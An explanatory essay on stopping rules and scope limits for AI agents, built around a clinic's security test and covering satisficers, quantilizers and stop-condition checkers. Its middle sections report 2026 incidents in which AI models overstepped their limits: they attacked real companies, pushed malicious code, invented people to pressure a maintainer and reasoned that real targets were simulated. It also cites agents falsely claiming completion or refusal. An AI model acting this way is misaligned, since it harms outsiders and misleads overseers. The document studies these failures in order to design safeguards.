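People use the word for two different designs. In one, the agent scores 1 if the clinic accepts the claim and 0 if it doesn't, so it gains nothing from extra success. But if the agent is uncertain, its expected score is the probability of acceptance. Arbital's *Mild optimization* points out that a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success therefore still ranks above one with 0.999. Giving every sufficient plan a value of 1, as the clinic might do under the trade-off rule, has the same weakness if the agent is unsure which plans are sufficient.

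In the other design, the agent accepts any plan whose expected score reaches the threshold. This does answer the argument, because the agent no longer values a rise from 99% to 99.9%. It may stop after reading the marker, but it could also download every record, since that plan reaches the threshold too.

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that an agent of this second kind might turn itself into a maximiser, which always chooses the plan with the highest expected score. A maximiser does at least as well on the goal as a satisficer, so if the agent can easily rewrite itself, becoming one may be the simplest way to reach the threshold.

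A reader of Armstrong's post gave an example in which a satisficer has to become a maximiser to reach its target. A game-show contestant wants to win at least nine paperclips on average. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, which she can refuse in order to get ten. A satisficer would accept the nine and average only 8.5. A maximiser would hold out for ten and average nine, so the contestant has to become one before the toss.

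The example depends on a target that her usual way of choosing can't reach. If the marker test already meets the clinic's standard, the agent doesn't need to rewrite itself. It still needs a way to choose among sufficient plans, and Armstrong acknowledged that a satisficer is indifferent between them. Under the least-harm rule, the agent chooses the marker test over the download.

An unreachable threshold is more dangerous. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* studies a learning model in which the agent's exploration doesn't settle if the satisfaction level is too high. This is another reason for the clinic to accept "not provable within these limits" as an answer.

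### Doubting whether the threshold has been reached

A defender of the original argument can reply that the agent might doubt whether it has reached 99%. It would then check its estimate, and then check whether it had done that correctly.

Whether the agent keeps checking endlessly depends on what the threshold measures. If the agent must continue until the clinic is actually convinced, it can always doubt that this has happened. If it must stop when its own estimate of the probability that the clinic is convinced reaches 0.99, an estimate of 0.996 is enough, even though it could be wrong. The sequential test uses the same kind of rule, since the evaluator stops when the ratio reaches the limit and doesn't check how certain the ratio is. Under such a rule, the agent checks endlessly only if it treats stopping as one more option to score.

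The drawback is that an overconfident agent will stop too early, which is a reason for the clinic to check the evidence itself. Telling the agent to *stay* above 99% would be worse. Armstrong noted that such an agent could blind itself or switch itself off so that no new information could lower its estimate. The clinic's agent might avoid reading the manager's reply for the same reason.

### Making further action costly

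If each extra action carries a penalty, the agent stops when the next one would gain less than the penalty. In the example above, the first extra action adds 0.009 to the probability of acceptance and the second adds 0.0009. With a penalty of 0.001 per action, the agent takes only the first. Even with a penalty of 0.000001, it takes only four.

This is a strong reply if the penalty reflects harm. If the site let the agent download everything in one request, a fixed penalty per request would be the same for a mass download as for reading one marker. Penalizing effort has a similar flaw. Arbital warns that an advanced agent might find it easiest to build a second AI to do the work, and that the second AI might have no such restraint.

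### Giving the agent other aims

People have other things to do, so they rarely keep checking something forever. An agent with 20 more clinics to test would also have a reason to move on, unless it could run enough copies of itself to do everything at once.

Extra aims don't help if they all reward the same behaviour. For example, someone who wanted a designer suit, a handbag and a watch could worry that each was fake and so have three things to check. Armstrong also observed that a designer can combine several thresholds into one by scoring the agent on whichever aim is furthest from its target. A reader replied that an agent with hundreds of such aims would find it harder to meet them all while ruining something else people valued. That is plausible, but a more direct option is for the clinic to give the agent the aim of keeping real records private, which conflicts with downloading them.

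### Setting a deadline

In the recent debate over whether narrow goals make AI safer, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagined an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or improving its own abilities would only delay the milk. One response is that the AI would deliver the milk first and then start checking that it had done so. If it found the milk missing, a late delivery would still be better than none.

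A goal of delivering the milk within ten minutes avoids this. Once the ten minutes are over, nothing the AI discovers can change whether it succeeded, so it gains nothing by checking. The clinic's one-hour limit could work the same way if the agent's goal is to prove the claim within that hour. But a deadline limits only how long the agent works, and the agent could copy 10,000 records in a few minutes.

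A recurring goal may also discourage endless checking. An AI that has to make ten million paperclips every year could use the whole Earth to recount this year's paperclips, but people might fight back and stop next year's production. If the clinic ran a test every month, an agent that took too much might lose its access before the next test. That would deter the agent only if it expected the clinic to notice.

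### Letting the verifier end the task

The clinic could accept the claim and cancel the agent's login. The agent could then do nothing more on the website to make acceptance more certain. This works even if the agent would rather continue, provided it has no other way in.

However, an agent that values acceptance might try to obtain it without proving the claim. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested a reward modelled on hunger, in which an agent earns points by reducing a need. Its total reward can't exceed the need it starts with plus any that builds up along the way. Yet on several tasks, standard learning agents exploited the signal instead of doing what the designer intended. Limiting the total reward therefore doesn't stop an agent from earning it in unintended ways. The clinic's agent should have no control over the program that records acceptance.

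### Mild optimisation, low impact and minimality

These remedies all give the agent a reason to stop, whereas mild optimisation changes how hard it pursues any goal. In Arbital's example, an AI told to paint one car pink paints it and stops, without trying to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score.

A low-impact agent can lack this quality. It might search through thousands of strange plans to push its measured impact towards zero. If the measure has a flaw, the agent is likely to find it, much as choosing the lowest of many harm estimates favours the ones that are wrongly low. The least-harm rule carries the same risk because it requires the agent to minimise harm. This risk matters little when the clinic has four familiar options. If the agent is inventing its own plans, the clinic could instead accept any sufficient plan with an estimated harm below 0.2.

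*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives mathematical support for holding back. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises an imperfect description of people's goals causes a catastrophe, unless the description contains an astronomical amount of information. If the agent's capabilities are limited tightly enough, some imperfect description still produces better results than people get today. The paper shows that such a description exists but doesn't give a way to write one.

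Under the *Minimality principle*, a plan's danger depends on the thinking it needs, not on how many risky-looking actions it contains. For example, searching for solutions in every field is more dangerous than searching in one. The AI should do the wider search rarely, where its programmers can see it, and only with permission. In *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky describes the aim as avoiding a dangerous search altogether rather than trying to ensure it returns a safe answer.

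| Idea | What it limits | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Low impact | The effects of a plan | Avoid plans that expose or change records |
| Mild optimisation | How hard the agent pushes for a better score | Accept a good plan without searching for a perfect one |
| Minimality | The kinds of thinking the plan needs | Try different forms of one request, and don't look for ways to manipulate the manager |

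### Quantilizers

The best-known formal version of mild optimisation is the quantilizer, which the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in a paper for a 2016 workshop. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution, such as the plans that careful human testers might choose, each with its probability. It then works as follows:

1. Rank the plans by how well they achieve the goal.
2. Keep the best ones until their probabilities add up to a chosen fraction, q.
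3. Choose one of these at random, in proportion to its original probability.

If a human would choose plan s with probability D(s), the quantilizer chooses it with a probability of at most D(s)/q. No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so for any cost that is never negative:

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the trusted distribution

According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary by the institute where Taylor worked, a quantilizer that chooses from the top 10% has at most ten times the expected harm of the trusted distribution. This limit also covers harms nobody has thought to measure, which the penalties in the previous sections can't guarantee.

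Suppose 1 in 100,000 human-like plans downloads all the clinic's records, doing 10,000 units of harm.

| Fraction q | Highest chance of a mass download | Highest expected harm from it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (copy the human testers) | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 100 | 100 |

If the agent always chose the plan with the strongest proof, it would download the records every time. With a quantilizer at q = 0.01, the chance of a download is at most 1 in 1,000. The expected harm from that chance could still be ten times that of reading one real record, so the clinic should remove mass downloads from the list of plans before the quantilizer chooses.

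The risk of a mass download also depends on how the clinic scores the plans. If it ranks them by strength of proof, the mass downloads will probably all be in the top 1%. If it only marks each plan as sufficient or insufficient, a mass download scores no higher than the marker test. If half of all human-like plans are sufficient, a random choice among the sufficient ones would produce a mass download at most once in 50,000 tests.

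*When to use quantilization* explains why the random choice is necessary. An agent that always picks a single plan could pick one with a huge hidden harm, even if the designer penalizes plans that humans rarely choose. Among all methods that raise no plan's probability above 1/q times its original value, quantilizing achieves the highest expected score.

A quantilizer also has less reason than a satisficer to create a maximiser. If the trusted testers almost never create one, the quantilizer rarely will either. But *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own method when it improves itself or builds other agents. Its restraint depends on what the testers normally do, so if they often hand work to other AI agents, the quantilizer may do the same.

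### The limits of quantilizers

The clinic's trusted distribution may include bad plans, because human testers sometimes take far too much, as the Dutch court cases showed. If 1 in 100 human-like plans copied everything, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could copy everything every time. Leaving out the bad plans would help, but someone would have to recognise them first.

The same limit applies to success. If only 1 in 10,000 human-like plans would find the weakness, this quantilizer has at most a 1 in 100 chance of finding it. The clinic could raise that limit by lowering q, but according to *Embedded Agency*, lowering q seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the agent fails, possibly without warning.

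Repeated use also weakens the protection. If a company ran 1,000 independent tests, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mass download, the chance of at least one mass download would be 63%. If the agent made three separate choices within one test, each with q = 0.01, some sequences could become a million times as likely as they would be for a human. Choosing one complete plan is safer than quantilizing each step. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions, but it generalises a case in which the harms are independent. They may not be independent at the clinic, where several requests that are harmless on their own might together crash the server.

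The guarantee also covers only hidden harms. Human testers may do useful things that nobody wrote into the goal, such as mentioning another fault they noticed, and a quantilizer could do these less often. *When to use quantilization* concludes that if hidden effects can be good or bad without limit, only copying the trusted distribution gives any guarantee.

### Stop conditions that can be checked outside the agent

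Current agents often misjudge whether they have finished. In *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026), AI models carried out tasks in simulated homes, such as turning on a lamp, and had to report when they were done. They saw only camera images and received no signal that an action had worked. Two models, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B, each achieved the required result in about 40% of episodes. Doubao also reported it correctly in 37% of all episodes, but InternVL did so in only 17%. In some episodes, models reached the goal and kept acting.

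In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) asked models to label their progress during simulated customer service. Once the researchers removed some formatting that their program couldn't read, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly labelled every unfinished stage after it started making changes. When the task was complete, it recognised this only 48% of the time, and its errors all named an earlier stage. Two older models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5, had the opposite weakness, as they were right at least 87% of the time at the end but at most 12% of the time midway.

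These results measure what models reported, and a model that mislabels a finished task might still stop. But they are a good reason not to rely on the agent's own report of whether it has finished. In a separate experiment across nine models, the researchers removed a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. False claims of completion rose from 6% to 64%, although the task was no closer to being finished.

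Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, tested an outside program that lets an agent finish only if recorded evidence supports every required claim. The program checks that each piece of evidence exists, came from a successful action and concerns the right subject, then recalculates the answer. In 66 runs that began with incomplete evidence, agents using this program never stopped with an unsupported claim, while agents using a more permissive controller did so 40 times. Agents using the stricter program needed about one extra decision per run and completed slightly more tasks with proper support.

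Liu's program is designed to prevent an agent from stopping too soon. It checks the evidence when the agent proposes to finish, so an agent that never does could keep going until it ran out of turns. The clinic needs a program that checks after every response and ends the session as soon as the proof is complete. Like Liu's, this program can work only if the listed requirements are right and the records are accurate.

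| Stop condition | How the clinic can check it | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The site has sent the marker to Test Patient 1 | A program compares each outgoing page with the marker | How many other records are open |
| The agent has made 22 requests for the test record | A counter on the server | Whether another attempt would have worked |
| One hour has passed | The login expires | How much the agent did in that hour |
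| The agent has requested a record it isn't allowed to open | A program compares the record number with the two permitted ones | Whether real data appeared elsewhere, such as in an error message |
| The site has slowed down | A monitor measures response times | Whether the agent caused it |

Only the first of these shows that the agent has proved the claim. If one of the others ends the test, the clinic should record the claim as unproved, even if the agent reports success.

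A limit also has to cover everything the agent can start. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 faults in 47 of them that could let an agent repeat costly actions without an effective limit. In one project, the program called the model again whenever the model's output included a request for another web search. The loop could end if the output contained no such request, but Hou and colleagues don't count this as a real limit because it depends on the model's output. If the clinic counted only the agent's direct requests, a script written by the agent could keep sending requests after the agent had stopped. The clinic should count every request made with the test login, whichever program sends it.

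Ending the session should close the patient website but leave the report form open. The agent can then explain what it did, including anything that went wrong, but can't collect more evidence.

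## Keeping the agent inside what it was authorised to touch

The clinic's limits work only if the agent correctly recognises what they cover. One limit forbids opening real patients' records. If the agent wrongly decides that the whole website is a practice copy filled with invented people, it could open all 10,000 records and report that it had obeyed the rule. AI agents made mistakes like this in several security tests in 2026, and some of the agents broke into real companies' systems.

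### A sealed test with an open connection

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs for similar cases. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes three incidents, spread over six runs, in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

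All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises that used test environments from Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic had also set no limits on where the models could look for the flag, so they had no rule that would protect outsiders if the description of their surroundings was wrong.

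| Model | What it did | What it did when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name, and reached several hundred rows of its data | Recognised that the company was real, and continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, then used login details leaked by one of them to get further into a security company's systems | Considered that the internet might be real, decided it was simulated, and continued |
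| An internal research model (one run) | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded late in the run that the target was real, and stopped |

Anthropic was somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, stopped. But when Anthropic later restarted the run from the moment it had recognised a real company, the model backed away within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts, so its restraint in the original run may have been luck.

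Anthropic also found a fourth incident, from January 2026, among transcripts its first search had missed. This was the case in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't abandon an impossible task. The model had accidentally cut off its own target and tried to give up eight times. It also broke into an outsider's system and read one person's private information. In a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, Anthropic found no other cases as severe.

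OpenAI (2026) reports that Irregular's faulty set-up affected OpenAI's models too, and that one of them exploited a real website whose address happened to match the name of a fictional target.

### What a flag leaves out

A correct flag proves that the agent obtained it, but not how. An agent that breaks into a real company on the way gets the same score as one that follows the intended route. An agent that stops at the boundary gets nothing, so if the permitted route is blocked, the scoring favours crossing the boundary.

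Suppose the permitted route offers a 10% chance of getting the flag and a forbidden route offers 50%. An agent that cares only about the flag does better by taking the forbidden route. If the verifier detects 90% of forbidden routes and rejects those flags, the chance of getting an accepted flag that way falls to 5%, and the agent does better by taking the permitted route. The clinic's marker would have the same flaw if the clinic checked only the marker, because an agent could steal it from a backup server. The clinic's instruction avoids this by requiring the logs to confirm how the agent read the marker.

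An agent can cross a boundary even when it has been named, as AISI's tests in late July 2026 show. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs, in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters for dangerous cyber activity. In ten of the runs, it found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

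In the most serious run, Mythos 5 mistook an unrelated open-source project for part of the exercise. It proposed a malicious change to the project's code and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

According to OpenAI, AISI's instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they couldn't. The instructions didn't cover how the agents could use the internet. Some of them also mistakenly prohibited the intended route to the flag. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried that route in seven of the ten runs in which it was prohibited.

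Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine of 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). The other five models stayed in scope in all 44 of their runs, but with so few runs their true combined rate could still be 6% or 7%. Anthropic's own figure of six runs in 141,006 is far lower, but in many of those runs the model may never have come across the open connection, so it is a poor guide to what a model does when it finds one.

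### Mistaken beliefs about what is real

In July, Anthropic said that its models had "arguably reasonably" taken real systems for simulated ones. Security test designers do add realistic details, so realism doesn't prove that a target is real. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and said that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their beliefs. It now faulted the models for biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way lets them carry on, and for recklessness, which means being ready to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

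One experiment supports the charge of bias particularly well. Anthropic took each result that Mythos 5's tools had returned during the incident and showed it, without context, to a separate copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly identified such signs in only about 1% of its actions. It could read the evidence correctly but rarely did so while it had a task to finish.

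Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found a similar pattern in the AISI incident. The open-source project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and Mythos 5 often concluded from this that the maintainer was an AI character planted by the test's designers. But a human programmer who uses an AI assistant would have the same file, so it is little evidence either way. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated, whereas honest mistakes would probably have pointed in both directions.

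Anthropic also tested whether better evidence would have stopped its models. Its researchers went back to a point before the harmful actions, added a piece of information, and let the model continue.

| Model | Information added | How often the model went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23%, almost always only to read |
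| Opus 4.7 | A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was live on the public internet | 0% by the original route |

Signs that the target was real barely changed what either model did, but they did change what Mythos 5 wrote. At one point, the share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. Only plain statements stopped the models, and even then Mythos 5 looked for a simulated substitute in 22% of replays.

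Plain statements of scope can also become less effective as the agent takes more turns. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the researchers reminded it of the scope immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. The clinic's agent may make dozens of requests after reading its instruction, so the clinic can't assume that one clear warning at the start will keep working.

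Asking an agent whether it understands its limits doesn't keep it within them either. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the attack on the open-source project from a summary of Mythos 5's earlier work. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With all 16 included, the model usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person, yet it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples. Five of the six other models they tested also attacked frequently in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would cause harm.

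### Who or what was at fault

Anthropic at first mainly blamed the faulty set-up, and it still believes its incidents wouldn't have happened if the test had been sealed as planned. That is almost certainly true, but internet access doesn't explain why an agent would misuse it. At AISI, every agent had internet access, yet 112 of the 122 runs stayed in scope.

Unclear instructions explain some of the rest. AISI hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to leave outside systems alone, because it had assumed that models with safety training wouldn't need to be told. Anthropic thinks its own models would probably have stayed off the internet if it had stated clearly which systems were in scope. The operator's message that stopped Opus 4.7 supports this view. But Mythos 5 tried to use routes that AISI had expressly forbidden, which suggests that unclear instructions aren't the full explanation.

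AISI puts more weight on the agent's persistence in looking for ways to solve a hard task. It suspects that nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, but it also saw agents go out of scope in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

People usually want an agent to persist, so the difficulty is teaching it when to give up. Anthropic built some training tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately and rewarded a model for accepting failure. It left these out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and now considers this a mistake. The released model averaged about 4.1 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, while a version with a wider range of such training averaged about 2.8.

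The remaining explanation is misalignment, meaning the model's own tendencies differ from what its developers intended. Anthropic and AISI's researchers now accept this as part of the cause. The best evidence is how differently models behave under the same conditions. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated security exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

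These rates are hard to apply to real systems. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tools were returning fabricated results. The newer Claude models behaved much better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about this improvement. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the models were careful because they recognised a test.

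The software developer Simon Willison (2026) found the AISI incident "entirely unsurprising" because AISI had given agents an offensive task, removed the filters that normally block attacks, and left them free to reach the whole internet. This criticism of the test's design is hard to rebut, and AISI admits that it was too slow to reconsider internet access as models became more capable. These conditions help explain how an attack could reach outsiders, but they explain less well why Mythos 5 went out of scope so much more often than other models with the same access.

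Each incident happened because a route was open and an agent was willing to take it. Removing either condition would have prevented the harm, but a test's designer can check that a route is closed much more easily than that an agent is unwilling to take it.

Anthropic and AISI were also investigating tests they had commissioned or run themselves. According to The Decoder, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has argued that outside researchers should ideally investigate the "motives" behind such behaviour, or at least review the findings. Anthropic signed an agreement in September that gives METR at least eight weeks to examine Anthropic's four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff. AISI is also giving METR its transcripts.

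### A limit that doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs

The clinic's list of permitted records also protects patients if the agent is wrong about what is real. A rule against opening real records requires the agent to judge which records are real, whereas an agent allowed to open only two specific record numbers has no permission to open a third, even if it thinks the whole site is invented. The clinic also shouldn't describe the site as a simulation or say that the agent has no internet access unless someone has checked. The list should cover tools as well as targets. For example, if the agent needs the internet to download one program, the clinic should permit only that download.

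A program outside the model should then enforce the list. AISI (2026) now says that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. At the clinic, a filter between the agent and the website could pass on requests for the two test records and block everything else. This is safer than ending the session after a forbidden request, because by then the agent may already have seen a real patient's file. The agent's computer should have no other way to reach the clinic's network or the internet.

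The filter should ignore the agent's explanations. Anthropic tested one of its AI monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. A different system, which assesses each action before it happens, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because the research model's actions looked like a normal security exercise. A filter that compares a record number with a list does not have to judge whether an action is simulated or part of a normal exercise.

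Live monitoring is still useful for whatever the filter misses. The incident at AISI began on 25 July, but staff discovered it only on 28 July, when a general security alert picked up unusual traffic. They then stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI is now building monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

### Doubt as a reason to stop

An agent that isn't sure whether a target is real should stop, even if it thinks the target is probably fake. When Anthropic's researchers questioned Mythos 5 about a target, the model estimated a 5% chance that the target was real. They asked why it was going ahead despite that chance, and it lowered its estimate to at most 2%.

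Even the lower figure wouldn't justify a dangerous action. If the clinic's agent believes there is a 1% chance that the 10,000 records are real, downloading them has an expected harm of 100, compared with 0.1 for the marker test. The two would be equal only if the agent put the chance that the records are real at 1 in 100,000. A few odd details on a website can't support that much confidence that they are fake.

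An agent with this rule might rarely finish a test. In more than half of their runs in AISI's simulated exercises, most of the models raised the question of whether internet services were simulated. Stopping therefore has to be easy and carry little penalty. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a new instruction that let it end the task without penalty if its environment had failed. The model ended the task within four turns in every replay that started from the point where its target had disappeared, but within ten turns in only 40% of replays that started from the point where it was debating whether the internet was real. The clinic still needs its filter, because an exit seems to work better when the task has plainly failed than when the agent is merely in doubt.

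### Checking that the task can be done

Before a test in a simulated network, someone should complete the task by the intended route, under the same limits as the agent. This would have exposed AISI's faulty instructions, and AISI now plans to check that its tasks are solvable. The check may have to continue during the test. The research model's problems began when its target machine, which was set to run for only 24 hours, shut down while the model was still working.

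The clinic doesn't know whether the weakness exists, so it can't check everything in advance. It can confirm that the agent's login works, that the marker is in place and that the test record opens normally for its owner. If the site is secure, the agent will have no permitted way to get the marker, which is one more reason to accept "not provable within these limits" as an answer.

### Realism against containment

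AISI had allowed models internet access to match the tools a human attacker would have, because they might seem less capable without it than they are. Anthropic reports that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

How much this restriction limits what a test can show depends on the result. In AISI's later test on the Zero Energy range, two OpenAI models had no internet access and still broke in on every run they completed. That was enough to prove the claim, so open access could only have added risk. If the models had failed, AISI wouldn't have known whether they lacked the skill or just the tools. It could then have supplied a fixed set of tools inside the sealed network before considering a wider connection.

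Restraint is harder to measure than skill in a sealed test, because the test has to imitate the outside world and a model that notices the imitation may behave better or worse than it would outside. The model can still show its skill against a target it knows is fake, but its willingness to attack that target is weak evidence of what it would do to a real one. Anthropic suspects that training in simulated environments may lead models to assume, when unsure, that they are in a simulation. Testing restraint on unsuspecting outsiders would give better evidence, but it would expose them to the harm that the test is about.

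Using a real target whose owner has agreed to the test avoids part of this conflict. The clinic's website is real, so the agent has no imitation to detect, and the filter lets it reach only the records of two invented patients. The clinic could also log blocked requests for other records. This would show whether the agent had tried to leave the scope, and the agent would not receive any real files.

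## Judging whether a demonstration proved enough or went too far

After the test, the clinic has the agent's report, the website's logs and a record of every request. It has to decide whether the agent proved the claim and whether the agent did more than it needed to.

### A procedure for the verdict

1. Check that the evidence supports the exact claim, to the standard fixed beforehand.
2. Remove each action in turn and ask whether the remaining evidence would still prove the claim. If it would, the action was excess.
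3. Check every action, including the failed ones, against the written scope.
4. Compare the harm the agent did with the harm of the least harmful authorised plan that would have been sufficient.

Suppose the clinic ran the test without its filter, and the agent read the marker, then opened a real patient's record to be sure.

| Action | Is the claim still proved without it? | In scope? |
|---|---|---|
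| Log in as Test Patient 1 | No, because the later requests need the login | Yes |
| Open Test Patient 1's own record | Yes | Yes |
| Request Test Patient 2's record and get the marker | No, once the real record is left out | Yes |
| Open a real patient's record | Yes | No |

The agent proved the claim but went too far. It did 1.1 units of harm when 0.1 would have been enough. Opening its own test record was also unnecessary, but the clinic had permitted it and it harmed nobody.

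The comparison in step 4 reveals a fault that the removal test misses. Suppose the clinic had authorised both options B and C, and the agent had opened only the real record. The removal test would not flag that action as excessive, because the claim would be unproved without it. But the marker would have proved the claim with a tenth of the harm.

### Removing actions in the right order

*TrajEvolve* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a mechanical version of the removal test to train agents. It deletes a step from a successful run, along with any later steps that become impossible without it, and replays the rest. If the task still succeeds, it labels the deleted steps redundant. On simulated household tasks, successful runs by agents trained this way averaged 7.9 steps, compared with 11.3 for a standard training method.

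The program tests the steps in the order the agent took them and removes each redundant step before testing the next. In the clinic example, this order would give the wrong answer. The program would remove the marker request first, because the real record also proves the claim, and the real record would then look necessary. The clinic should test the most harmful action first.

*Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, describes a method that detects such overlaps with Shapley values. A Shapley value is an action's average contribution across all the orders in which the actions could be added. The marker and the real record would each get half the credit for the proof. That reveals the overlap, but the clinic still needs its harm figures to decide which action the agent should have skipped.

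Some actions are unnecessary only as a group. If the agent logs out for no reason and then logs in again, removing only the second login would break the rest of the test, although the agent could have skipped both steps. A reviewer therefore has to try removing groups of actions. Twenty actions form more than a million groups, so the reviewer would pick likely ones, such as an action and a later one that undoes it.

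Wen and colleagues also label every step that only gathers information as necessary by default, because deleting it from a replay doesn't change the result. At the clinic, reading is the main harm, and this default would excuse it. The clinic has to ask whether the evidence that remains without the step would convince the verifier, rather than whether the replay would succeed.

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) rejects removing a step as a test of what caused a decision, because removal puts the system in a situation outside its normal operation. One alternative is to let the agent choose the step again and see what changes. The objection to removal is a good one if the question is what the agent would have done without the step. But the clinic only has to decide whether the evidence would still be enough with one item missing, which doesn't require rerunning the agent.

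### What the agent knew at the time

Suppose the agent's first five requests for the test record fail and the sixth returns the marker. Under the removal test, all five failures count as excess, but the agent couldn't have known which request would work. A fairer test is whether, given what the agent had seen so far, some less harmful authorised action was at least as likely to provide the proof.

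Judging an action by its outcome can also be too lenient, because a reckless action may happen to do no harm. In *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three models tried to transfer $5 million in a simulation where they should have held back. The transfers failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

Their benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The two tasks in a pair differ by one change, such as a missing detail or a failed tool, so that the agent should act in one and hold back in the other. An agent passes only if it gets both right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. A program checks whether the agent took any critical action, and an AI judge reads the agent's final answer.

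The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs. On average, models succeeded on 81% of the tasks they should have completed and 59% of those they should have declined, so their skill at completing tasks was a poor guide to whether they would decline when they should.

In some tasks, the reason to stop appeared only after the agent had started work, and in 74% of the failures on these tasks, a tool had already shown the agent the warning sign. A reviewer can therefore often use the log to establish what an agent had seen, without relying on the agent's own account of its beliefs, which proved unreliable in the 2026 incidents. The reviewer should also count facts the agent could have checked safely and easily, so that an agent can't excuse itself by not looking.

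The log also matters because in 2.6% of the runs where agents should have held back, they acted and then claimed to have refused. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory.

### Completed tasks with unauthorised extras

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how often agents do what they were asked but also do something else. Its benchmark, SABench, has 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task lists the changes the user has authorised. A program replays the agent's changes, checks whether they achieve the goal, and separately flags any that are not on the list.

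In one task, the user asked for a reply to a client's complaint. Four of the 11 models sent the reply and also added a comment to a linked support ticket. The client would have had a reply without the comment, so the comment was excessive as well as unauthorised.

| Runs counted | Share with an unauthorised change |
|---|---|
| All 2,211 runs | 15.2% |
| Runs that met the goal | 12.8% |
| Runs on ambiguous tasks | 38.8% |
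| Runs that met the goal on the 156 unambiguous tasks | 4.1% |

The 4.1% figure is a better estimate than the 12.8% figure of how often an agent completes a clear request but oversteps. Of the 252 runs behind the 12.8%, 192 come from the 45 ambiguous tasks, where the right response is to ask a question before changing anything. These tasks have no goal to check, so the program counts the goal as met whatever the agent does.

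Models with similar success rates could differ greatly in how often they made unauthorised changes, so a client who compared only success rates would miss the difference. DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal in 87.6% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 88.1%, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

The boundary is partly a matter of judgement. Three people independently reviewed 106 changes without seeing the program's verdicts. They reached no clear majority on 28, and their majority matched the program's verdict on 72 of the other 78. Counting only changes that outsiders could see would halve the overall rate to 7.6%.

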